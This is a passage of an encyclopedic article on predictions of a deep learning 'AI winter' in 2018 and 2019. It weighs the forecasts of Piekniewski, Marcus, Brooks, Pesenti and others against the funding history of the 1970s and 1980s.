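# Predictions of an imminent deep learning winter in 2018 and 2019

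## What an AI winter is, and where deep learning stood in early 2018

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence research fall sharply. Histories of the field usually list two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. In 2018 and 2019, some researchers, bloggers and journalists predicted a third. They argued that deep learning, the technique behind most of that decade's AI successes, was reaching its limits, and that disappointed investors would soon invest elsewhere.

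Writers differ on what has to decline for a period to count as an AI winter. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) defines it as a period of reduced progress as well as reduced funding and interest. That definition excludes periods when research advances although money is scarce, and such periods have occurred. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that in 1996, during what many accounts still call a winter, a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial machines that read handwritten cheques.

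The dates of AI winters are also imprecise. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs and put them on one "temperature" scale from +10 to −10. The combined chart shows 1995 to 2010 as cold, although the second winter is usually said to have ended by 1993.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" was already in use when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the field's prospects at its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened with a worst case. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, collapses within five years as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". Japan's government gives up on its Fifth Generation computer project, every startup fails,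 big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", a name that had already prompted a joke about nuclear winter. He thought both this scenario and a milder version were unlikely.

*AI Winter*, an encyclopedia entry (Umbrello, 2021), credits the AI researcher Daniel Crevier with describing winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, then to funding bodies, and serious research stops. This theory is not in the transcript of the 1984 panel, though popular accounts often attribute it to that panel. Two of the panellists rejected parts of it.

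Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried instead about large firms, which were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, he expected company presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense and research funding to disappear. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointment leads to cuts at all. He listed four things customers might misjudge: what tasks AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how many projects succeed, and how few mistakes a finished system makes. In each case he expected the customer to end up better informed and still interested. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a precedent from a navy command where he had worked. Practically every computing project there ran into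 trouble and many failed, but the government kept buying because many others succeeded, some of them in key areas.

The optimists were wrong that time. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a winter began about five years after the panel. But one winter does not show that disappointment always drives funders away, and people asked John McDermott's question again in 2018, when much more money was at stake.

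### How deep learning works

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar ones. Each small calculation, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as "replace anything negative with zero". With two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*), where *f* is the fixed rule. The weights *w* and the constants *b* are the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. In a network for images, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

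No engineer chooses the weights. They come from training, which runs roughly as follows. The network receives an example, say a photograph with the label "cat", and produces an output. A formula turns the gap between output and label into a single number, the error *L*. An algorithm, backpropagation, then works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

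*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over millions of examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had presented the method in *Nature* in 1986, but it needed far more data and computing power than most laboratories could supply at the time.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In a plain network, each parameter requires about six operations per example, two to produce the output and four to work out the corrections. A network with a million parameters that sees ten million examples therefore needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the examples quadruples the compute. So when people argued about the limits of deep learning, they were partly arguing about how much each further multiplication of compute would improve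 the results.

Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which they compare systems' scores. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer shows progress. When scores level off, therefore, the technology may have stalled, or the test may have become too easy to show further improvement.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system gets a numerical reward for good outcomes rather than a correct answer for each example, and training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. The reward carries little information. After a board game of two hundred moves, it may be a single number for a win or loss, with no indication of which moves were good. These systems tend to have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need a great many attempts to learn a task.

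### The boom up to early 2018

People usually date the boom from 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right answer about 15% of the time, and the next best entry about 26%. Other computer vision groups soon switched to deep networks.

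In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's networks first on the moves of human experts and then by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of themselves. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play it against itself millions of times without risk.

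A public road has none of these advantages, yet self-driving cars became the most visible promise of the boom. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have driverless cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla did not make the drive by then. Mitchell recalls that self-driving cars were expected to arrive in 2020, and cites this expectation alongside Drew McDermott's line about vehicles that fail to roll.

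Still, the mood in early 2018 was confident. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), a survey from March of that year, lists the two winters and describes the current period as AI's third spring, which for the time being "looks like it is here to stay". In the same month, Garvey (2018) called AI "once again a promising technology" in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, and noted that it had also been one in the late 1950s and the 1980s. In December 2019, the machine-learning researcher Eric Jang (2019) posted extracts from the 1984 transcript in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* because so much of it could have been written 35 years later.

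### Three claims in one forecast

In 2018, "winter is coming" could mean at least three things, and many forecasts did not distinguish between them. It could mean that deep learning had reached a technical limit, where more data, larger models and more computing power no longer brought worthwhile gains. It could mean that products would arrive late or do less than companies had promised. Or it could mean that funding would collapse. Any of these claims can be true without the others, though they feel like a single prediction because each seems to lead to the next.

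A technique can hit a technical wall and still be useful. If image recognition had never become more accurate than it was in early 2018, companies could have gone on selling photo search and factory inspection for years, and their investors would have had little reason to leave. Something like this happened to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules. The industry around them failed, but Senator (2026) notes in *Implications for AI Research* that rule processing survived as an ordinary feature of databases from Oracle and other companies.

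Products can also disappoint while the technology improves quickly. Suppose a self-driving car needed human help once every hundred miles last year and now needs it once every thousand. It has improved tenfold but still can't go out without a driver. Investors may also decide that a late product is worth the wait.

Investors can also withdraw for reasons that have little to do with the technology. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, they fled internet companies even though internet use kept growing. A recession or a rise in interest rates could likewise lead them to pull money out of AI, even while its systems were improving and its customers were satisfied.

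Evidence for one of these claims is therefore only weak evidence for another. Benchmark scores that level off are evidence about a technical wall, while delays to self-driving cars are evidence about products. To predict a funding collapse from either, a forecaster also needs a premise about how investors behave, and John McDermott disputed that premise in 1984.

### A test for a funding collapse

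A prediction that funding will dry up is hard to check unless it specifies how far funding must fall. In 2023, Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, proposed defining an AI winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual worldwide investment in AI. Grunewald reasoned that a winter must include a fall in funding, whatever happens to excitement, and gave a 5% chance of such a drop by 2030. No forecaster of 2018 had agreed to this threshold, which came about five years after the first forecasts, but anyone with a consistent series of investment figures can apply it.

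Grunewald called the drop a "drawdown", a finance term for a fall from a previous peak. The test is met in the first year when investment is at or below half of its highest earlier annual level.

If investment fell from 100 to 75 in one year and then recovered, many startups would fail and newspapers would write about a winter. The test would not be met, which is reasonable because a single bad year is not "a period of years". If investment instead kept falling by a quarter each year, it would go from 100 to 75, 56 and then 42, and would cross the threshold in the third year. Measuring from the peak catches a slow decline that a year-to-year comparison would miss.

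A bust confined to one industry is harder to judge. If self-driving cars took 15 of every 100 dollars of AI investment and all of it vanished, the total would fall only to 85. With spending elsewhere unchanged, one industry can trigger the test only if it accounts for at least half of the total. An AI winter is a claim about the whole field, though an engineer who has lost a job at a car company may find this result absurd. In the 1980s, a bust in expert systems could spread across the field because AI had few other products. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), the phrase "expert systems" was at its peak as common in print as "artificial intelligence".

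The threshold makes it easier for the forecasters to be right in one respect, because investment can plunge without a winter in any wider sense, as the dot-com case shows. But a lasting fall of 40% would not count, even though it would hurt many people.

It also leaves out interest, which is half of the definition of a winter and does not always move with funding. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh reports that membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers in the 1970s, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while DARPA was placing more conditions on its grants. Haigh concludes that the winter of the 1970s never happened, although the few elite laboratories that had depended on DARPA money may well have experienced one.

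Total investment in AI also doesn't show which approaches researchers are pursuing. During the AI boom of the 1980s, neural networks, the approach that became deep learning, were neglected. The leading textbooks ignored them or, in the case of Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, dismissed them in two sentences. If investors had moved all their money from deep learning to a rival technique after 2018, a forecaster who had predicted deep learning's decline would have been right, but total investment in AI would not have shown it.

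Public grants involve less money but matter more to universities. If grants make up 5% of AI investment, halving them cuts the total by 2.5%, too little to notice in the worldwide figure. In the winter that followed the 1980s boom, Haigh finds no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers had fewer openings.

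## Who forecast a winter in 2018 and 2019, and what they claimed

The best-known forecast of a third winter was *AI winter is well on its way*, which Filip Piekniewski published on his personal blog on 28 May 2018. He wrote that the story of an AI revolution was starting to crack. Piekniewski worked on computer vision and had proposed an alternative to mainstream deep learning, so he knew the field well but also had a rival idea to promote. By late October, by his own count, the post had nearly 250,000 views, and Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC had picked it up.

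### Piekniewski's grounds

Piekniewski looked for underlying trouble, though he conceded that nothing looked wrong on the surface. The field's main conference was oversubscribed, companies put AI in all their press releases, and Elon Musk was still promising self-driving cars.

Some of Piekniewski's evidence was the behaviour of well-known researchers. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, was tweeting less. Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist. Other leading researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, which Piekniewski thought they were doing to secure future grants. He inferred that Google and Facebook were slowly losing interest in this kind of research. He called these signs "just the body language", and they were weak evidence. A new job title can have many explanations, and a researcher who courts governments may want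 public money in addition to a company's.

Piekniewski read a chart of computing power from OpenAI as evidence that extra compute was producing little improvement in image recognition. He also argued that driving would be hard to learn with the "end-to-end" approach that the chip company Nvidia promoted, in which a single network turns camera images into driving commands. An image consists of tens of thousands of numbers, while a command to steer or brake is one or two, so each training example contains a huge number of possible patterns and very little information about which of them matter. A network can match the human driver on its training data by relying on accidental features of the scenery, and then make mistakes on a road without them. He proposed making networks predict their whole sensory input as well as the action, so that training would have many more predictions to correct.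 Large language models, which learn by predicting text, use a related idea.

He gave most weight to self-driving cars, where he thought deep learning was failing in the real world. Developers had missed their deadlines, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March.

Piekniewski made all three claims: deep learning had reached its limits, its most important product would not arrive, and a collapse would follow. He expected the decline to affect deep learning and "probably" AI in general.

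He wrote that predicting an AI winter is like predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point although nobody can tell exactly when. He gave no date beyond "perhaps sooner rather than later", and he had no idea how deep the winter would be.

The comparison is reasonable, since an engineer can see that a bridge is overloaded without knowing which lorry will bring it down. But it commits the forecaster to very little. Suppose that a crash has the same probability *p* in every year. The probability of at least one crash within *n* years is then

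1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of a winter starting in any given year, is 5%, the chance of one starting is about 40% within ten years and 92% within fifty. Someone who thinks a winter is unlikely in any given year can therefore agree with Piekniewski that one is nearly certain eventually. An investor or a graduate student choosing a field in 2018 needed to know *p*, which can't be worked out from "sooner rather than later".

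### Why investors would leave

Many readers objected that AI was already making money, unlike in the 1970s and 1980s. In June 2018, Piekniewski answered them in a follow-up post, later called the addendum. It contains the most explicit argument for a funding collapse that any of the forecasters made, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Whether a winter comes depends on the returns that investors expect, which grow with the amount they have put in. What AI earns today is beside the point.
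2. If reality falls short of those expectations, a winter follows.
3. The largest expectations rest on self-driving cars, and these make economic sense only if they need neither a safety driver nor a remote operator.
4. Of all the applications of AI, such cars are the least likely to succeed.

So a winter will come, even if AI's other products are profitable.

The point about expectations is a good one, because you can't tell from current revenue alone whether a startup is a success for its investors. A startup that earns $10 million a year is a success if they valued it at $50 million and a disaster if they valued it at $5 billion.

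In late 2019, *AI Winter Sets In* (deeplearning.ai, 2019), a newsletter article from Ng's education company, nevertheless cited revenue as a reason to doubt a winter. It included a winter among several Halloween fears but saw little sign of one, because AI was generating significant income and its researchers depended less than ever on government and institutional funding. This answers Piekniewski only if the source of the money matters, and it does. A venture fund eventually has to sell its shares to somebody else at a higher price, whereas Google and Facebook could pay for research out of advertising profits without finding a new buyer. According to the same article, DeepMind had cost Google's parent company $570 million as of 2018, and some observers feared that this expense would shake confidence across the industry. The parent company could still afford it.

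Piekniewski partly recognized that funding might continue despite disappointing results. Google's self-driving project was about ten years old, and he expected it to last another ten unless one of its cars killed somebody. On that view, one of the richest companies in the world would keep funding the least promising application until about 2028, however badly the cars performed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that disappointment soon ends funding.

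The argument that trouble with cars would spread to the rest of AI is weaker still. Piekniewski called cars the focal point of investment but gave no share, and unless they took half of the money, their failure would also have to frighten investors away from other kinds of AI to cause a winter. He offered a rule that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI, but he did not explain why somebody who funds medical software should react so strongly to a car crash. The best reason is probably one he had touched on in May, when he complained that corporate publicity applied the term "AI" to everything. If companies sell unrelated products under one name, a scandal involving one product may damage the rest.

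The argument also depends on a premise he never listed, that no new product would replace cars in investors' hopes. He reviewed the existing applications (image search, speech recognition, perhaps surveillance, and software that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting) and noted that they were almost three years old. If something new had raised expectations while cars were lowering them, investors could have moved their money within AI without taking any out. OpenAI announced a candidate in February 2019, the text-generating model GPT-2. Piekniewski (2019), in *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, doubted that anyone could use it for anything beyond amusement. GPT-2 was not a product, but his forecast depended on judgements about the usefulness of new technology at least as much as on anything about cars, and he gave this one only a few sentences.

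### What could have refuted the forecast

Piekniewski used the addendum to correct readers who thought he meant that enthusiasm for AI was fading. He wrote that hype is a lagging indicator, which continues after the trouble has started because people who own shares in a bubble talk them up while quietly trying to sell. He said a winter "becomes official" only when no buyers are left, long after seed financing (the first small investments in new companies) has dried up.

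Bubbles do sometimes end this way, but the theory rules out most of the evidence an optimist could have offered. Under it, packed conferences and excited newspaper coverage are not evidence against a winter, because both lag behind the state of the field. Even a large investment might come from the last naive investor.

In May 2018 Piekniewski thought it a bad sign that OpenAI, DeepMind and the well-known researchers had gone quiet, but in May 2019 he thought loud claims were a bad sign, because he believed that those with the most to lose try hardest to pump up confidence in the final phase of a bubble. That spring OpenAI, until then a non-profit, began offering investors a capped profit, and the only reason he could think of was that it could no longer raise money as a non-profit. By November Microsoft had promised it $1 billion. In *AI update, late 2019*, Piekniewski (2019) conceded that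 this would keep OpenAI going for a while, and passed on rumours that much of the money would return to Microsoft as cloud computing fees.

Any of these readings might be right. But an observation supports a forecast only if it is more probable when the forecast is true than when it is false, and then its opposite must count against the forecast. If silence from the laboratories was evidence of a coming winter, noise from them should have made one somewhat less likely. Piekniewski could have replied that bubbles have a quiet phase and then a loud one, but he hadn't set out that order in advance.

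He did name one early indicator, seed financing. If investors had kept increasing their investment in new AI companies year after year, his account of how the winter would unfold would have been wrong, regardless of what newspapers reported. So the forecast could in principle be refuted, given figures on early investment and some limit on how long to wait.

In his 2018 and 2019 updates, Piekniewski reported individual failures rather than tracking such figures. The robot makers Rethink Robotics, Jibo and Anki closed, and Apple bought the self-driving startup Drive.ai, reportedly days before it would have run out of cash. Startups also fail in booms, so a list of failures means little without a count of the companies that opened or grew. The closest he came to evidence of a general retreat was in Canada, where the government of Ontario had reportedly cut its spending on AI, including money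 for the Vector Institute, the Toronto centre associated with Geoffrey Hinton. He called this "the first serious frostbite of the incoming winter", though it involved only one provincial government.

He could still make a checkable prediction and admit a mistake. In October 2018 he wrote that *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that had long defeated reinforcement learning, remained unsolved as far as he knew. Within days he added a note that OpenAI had solved it. In November 2019 he predicted that there would be no fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none until at least the end of 2023. He expected nothing really usable by 2025 and thought a usable system would require a scientific breakthrough. The Tesla predictions can be checked against their dates, but they concern a product and could all prove right without a single investor leaving AI.

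### Warnings that depended on an "if"

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, had raised the possibility of a winter five months before Piekniewski. He began *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) by asking whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and answered that it "may well be". The paper's epigraph is a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a popular programming library for neural networks. Chollet thought deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech.

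Chollet and Marcus made different claims. Chollet described deep learning as at or near a technical wall, with more effort bringing smaller gains on tasks it already did well. Marcus mostly argued that deep learning would need other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, the flexible kind that people have. That could be true even if deep learning kept improving at many useful tasks for decades. Marcus never defined what he meant by a wall, so readers could take him to be making either claim.

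Marcus's paper caused a quarrel even though he had written that deep learning was unlikely to disappear and that nobody needed to abandon it. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reported that deep learning researchers started the year's first Twitter debate about AI within 72 hours. Marcus later repeated in Nautilus that he did not hate deep learning and expected to use it again.

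Late in the paper, Marcus described another winter as one of the biggest risks of excessive hype. He acknowledged that AI had vastly more practical applications than in the 1970s, but some projects had already disappointed. Facebook had launched a general-purpose assistant called M in 2015 and later reduced it to a few well-defined tasks such as calendar entries. Marcus warned that if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or never reached full autonomy after so many promises, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn" in popularity and funding.

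This is close to Piekniewski's argument, which also centered on expectations for cars, but Marcus claimed less. He didn't predict that the cars would fail, or say that a downturn would certainly follow if they did. Because he wrote "could", his sentence would not have been strictly false if the cars had failed and investment had kept rising, though readers would have had reason to trust his reasoning less.

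Marcus's largest fear was that researchers would get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes things worse although a much better solution lies further off. They would keep refining models that gave quick results and neglect riskier ideas. That danger grows when funding for deep learning increases rapidly, so it is misleading to list Marcus simply as predicting a funding collapse, which is almost the opposite of his main worry.

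Robert Richbourg, a retired army officer and computer scientist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, addressed his warning to the Pentagon, where nearly 600 projects already included some AI. The defence magazine War on the Rocks published it on 10 May 2018 as *‘It’s Either a Panda or a Gibbon’* (Richbourg, 2018). The title refers to an image that a network labels a panda and then, after changes too slight for a person to notice, a gibbon. Richbourg thought history was beginning to repeat itself, with impressive results followed by heavy investment and an excitable press.

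Richbourg's most original point was a comparison with expert systems, which had failed partly because their builders could not collect enough of the human knowledge the programs needed. Neural networks need large quantities of labelled examples instead, and he asked whether this might turn out to be the same weakness. He thought military users would feel it first, because they keep their equipment out of sight and so have few pictures of it to train on. He called the defence industries poster children for "tiny data". The argument suggests that deep learning would disappoint in fields where data are scarce, but it gives little reason to expect a collapse everywhere, since some companies have billions of photographs.

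Richbourg wrote that a third winter "can be avoided" if policymakers and researchers recognise what the technology can't do and combine it with other methods. He was not confident that one would come. A warning like this is nearly impossible to score, because if no winter comes, the reason may be that people listened.

### One forecast, many articles

Eleanor Cummins's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (Popular Science, 2018) brought the subject to a wider public that August. She reported that some scientists remained convinced a winter was coming, and linked the danger to carmakers' public promises about self-driving cars, such as General Motors' 2019 target. She named Piekniewski among the critics who thought deep learning had slowed.

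Her best evidence was a calculation by Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Moore said that for driverless cars to be ready in the early 2020s, the number of times a safety driver has to step in would need to fall by more than 60% every year. Cummins put the actual improvement at 20% in some years and in single digits in others. These reductions compound. If interventions fall by a fraction *r* each year, a thousandfold reduction takes *n* years, where (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 1/1000. At 60% a year, *n* is between seven and eight. At 20% it is 31, and at 5% about 135.

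That is a serious argument that the product would be late, if the rates were right and stayed constant. Neither Moore's figures nor Cummins's show how investors would respond to a delay, and Cummins did not claim they did. She wrote that AI winters are hard to predict and vary widely in intensity.

In November, Brendan Dixon, a software architect, quoted her at length in *AI Winter Is Coming* (Mind Matters, 2018). Despite the title, Dixon answered "I don't believe so" to the question of whether AI was headed for another winter. He argued that earlier winters had come because the technology did not work, whereas some of the current systems did, and that people will pay for an idea as long as it works. He expected spectacular results to become rarer and worried more about biased data and forged videos. Yet a year later, in *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* (Mind Matters), Dixon recalled writing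 that the hype would likely give way to another winter, and congratulated himself on being right.

People who doubted that a winter was coming can thus be remembered, or presented in headlines, as having forecast one. Anyone counting articles in 2018 would also have counted one opinion more than once, because Popular Science used Piekniewski's post as a source and Mind Matters then used Popular Science. In his October update, Piekniewski cited the growing number of sceptical articles as a sign that the bubble was deflating, and said that the popularity of his own post was almost proof that something was going on. This was decent evidence that people had doubts, but hardly independent evidence that a winter was coming.

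### Pesenti's wall

The most senior person whom others cited to support the forecast of a winter was Jérôme Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook. In late 2019 he told Wired that companies should not expect to keep making progress just by building bigger deep learning systems with more data and computing power. "At some point we're going to hit the wall," he said, adding that in many ways they already had. Dixon quoted the remark as another gloomy forecast. The news site Mic made about as strong a claim in its headline, *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*.

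Pesenti had explained the problem more fully that July, at a conference that VentureBeat (2019) organised and reported on. He cited OpenAI's estimate that the compute used for the most advanced systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012. He said Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford to spend on one experiment. He still saw gains from additional compute and expected companies to keep using more of it, but with slower growth.

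He was plainly right about the rate. If the largest experiment of 2019 cost $1 million and the price of computing stayed the same, a tenfold increase each year would bring the cost to $1 billion in 2022 and $1 trillion in 2025. Falling computing prices would reduce these figures, but not nearly enough to make them affordable.

How high spending could climb before it slowed was a separate question, which depended on what companies and their backers were willing to pay. Pesenti's wall is therefore odd support for a prediction of funding collapse. Piekniewski described a failing technology driving investors away, whereas Pesenti described a limit set by money, which investors could raise by spending more. Pesenti gave no hint that he expected them to spend less. At the same conference, he said that the number of machine-learning engineers at Facebook outside his own team had tripled in a year,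 and that he wanted every engineer in the company to become one.

Others predicted something milder, an "AI autumn". In April 2019, TNW (2019) described the idea, which came from Jeffrey Bigham, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Bigham expected talented developers to do well by finding problems that were important enough to matter and narrow enough for machine learning to handle. The BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an ‘AI winter’?* (2020) reported the following January that "autumn" was a popular term. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, preferred that word, and some researchers thought "winter" was the wrong name for a period when billions of dollars were still going into AI. An AI autumn would mean lower expectations and perhaps slower progress, but not necessarily less investment.

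### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score it every year until 2050. Most entries had a year by which something would happen, or a year before which it would not. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) restates his predictions about deep learning. By 2020, the popular press would start to run stories that the era of deep learning was over. No earlier than 2021, venture capitalists would realize that a good investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning". Between 2023 and 2027, an agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge.

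Three years later, he counted the prediction about the press as fulfilled, citing an article in The Economist on AI's limitations. He admitted that he had been too pessimistic about the venture capitalists, since many of them had seen through the hype sooner than he expected. He said he had written that entry out of frustration.

These entries had dates but were still partly subjective. Brooks had to decide for himself when the press had reached the tipping point, and he had noted from the start that nobody could know exactly when investors changed their minds. Still, a reader could see whether his dates were too early or too late, and by roughly how much. Unlike Piekniewski, he predicted that investors would become choosier about what they bought, but not that they would leave AI.

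Piekniewski is the only person in the table below who forecast a collapse outright. Marcus, Richbourg and Cummins treated a collapse as possible, and the others wrote about limits, products or a change of mood.

| Author | Date | Claim | Time frame | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | January 2018 | The press declares deep learning over; venture capitalists want more than deep learning | By 2020 for the press; 2021 or later for investors | Mostly, though Brooks is his own judge |
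| Marcus | January 2018 | Deep learning may be near a wall; funding could fall if driverless cars disappoint | None | Weakly, because of "may" and "could" |
| Richbourg | May 2018 | History is starting to repeat itself, but a third winter is avoidable | None | No |
| Piekniewski | May and June 2018 | A winter is coming, because driverless cars will not repay investors | "Perhaps sooner rather than later" | Only once somebody adds a date and a size |
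| Popular Science (Cummins) | August 2018 | Broken promises about driverless cars could bring a winter | None | No |
| Mind Matters (Dixon) | November 2018 | No winter while the technology works | None | Partly: a collapse despite working products would refute it |
| TNW (Bigham) | April 2019 | An "autumn" of modest expectations and useful, narrow products | None | Barely |
| VentureBeat (Pesenti) | July 2019 | Compute for the largest experiments cannot keep growing tenfold a year | Limit already close | Yes, from records of training compute |
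| Piekniewski | November 2019 | No fully autonomous Teslas | 2020, and most likely to the end of 2023 | Yes |

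## The argument from the two earlier winters

Most people who warned of a third winter pointed to the earlier ones. Mind Matters made the strongest version of this argument in the subtitle of Dixon's 2018 article, writing that a wave of AI had crashed and taken research funding with it "roughly every decade since the late 1960s". That would make about five crashes, but most histories describe two, and Thomas Haigh accepts only one.

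### Britain and DARPA in the 1970s

The usual story of the first winter begins with James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. In 1971 the chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic research, asked him for an outsider's view of AI. Grant applications were increasing, and researchers in Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. Lighthill spent 39 days on his survey and finished it in July 1972. The council published it the next year with comments by four other scientists, in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

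Lighthill found respectable progress in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, though less than people had hoped. He saw little reason to fund the work meant to connect the two, such as robots that combined vision, movement and common sense. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. Programs avoided this problem only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

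He was right about the programs of his day but predicted later progress poorly. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but 24 years later a neural network from Bell Labs was reading cheques.

After the report, British academics and the council lost confidence in AI. The next major programme did not begin until after a review meeting in September 1982. But the report was less independent than it looked. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered Lighthill before he started, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council was worried about costs. Haigh goes further, saying that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from one Edinburgh laboratory, run by Donald Michie. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report, while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

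In the United States, the clearest cut was to speech recognition. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to programs that could understand continuous speech, and its manager, Lawrence Roberts, intended to continue for another five. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, although his advisers recommended 1,000. One program, HARPY, came close to the project's goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers decided that the project had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

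In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress had also restricted military research to work with a direct military use. DARPA began to demand interim reports and tangible results from AI researchers. Even so, the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much". This fits Haigh's view that there was no general winter in the 1970s, and makes the decade a weak precedent for a worldwide funding collapse.

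### Expert systems and Lisp machines after 1987

The evidence for a crash in the late 1980s is much stronger. The boom before it was in expert systems. Its leading example was XCON, which turned customers' orders at the computer maker DEC into lists of compatible parts. John McDermott, the panellist who in 1984 doubted that disappointment leads to cuts, designed it. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

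Other companies bought software to build their own expert systems, and most struggled to use it. Haigh explains that the product was supposed to replace scarce experts, but buyers had to hire new ones to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Few companies could afford that, especially as the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists.

The hardware business failed for a different reason. Researchers wrote much of their AI software in the language Lisp, and several companies sold expensive computers with processors designed to run it. This market collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could by then run Lisp well enough that customers had little reason to buy a special machine. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared in roughly a year, and it would have been in trouble even if expert systems had done everything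 their makers promised.

At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up on the self-driving land vehicle at the centre of its Strategic Computing programme, partly because of budget cuts and partly because its leaders had come to prefer high-performance computing. But its speech recognition work was going well. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* reproduces a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about "Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

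Expert systems survived on a smaller scale. In the late 1990s the National Research Council cited estimates of more than 12,000 in use and a North American market of about $250 million a year.

### The analogy with 2018

In February 2018, three months before Piekniewski's post, the programmer Tom MacWright set out the argument from history in *Remember the winter*. In his account, researchers get striking early results, people extrapolate from them to general intelligence, and funding follows. The systems then turn out to work only on narrow tasks, the public notices, and the funders leave. MacWright added that he was not betting against AI and that the winters might be over for good. TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?* (2018) gave much the same history that November and predicted a "reality check" rather than a winter.

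The promises made in 2018 were similar to the earlier ones. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation. Scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that machine intelligence might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Carmakers' promises in 2018 were more modest, but they had closer dates, and anyone could check whether cars still had drivers.

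Investment was heavy in each boom, though on very different scales. *AI Winter Sets In* cites figures from PricewaterhouseCoopers and CB Insights showing that venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018. Before adjusting for inflation, that is about 23 times what Japan's government spent on its Fifth Generation project in ten years. The difference doesn't much favour either side, because a larger industry can survive larger losses but its investors also expect more back.

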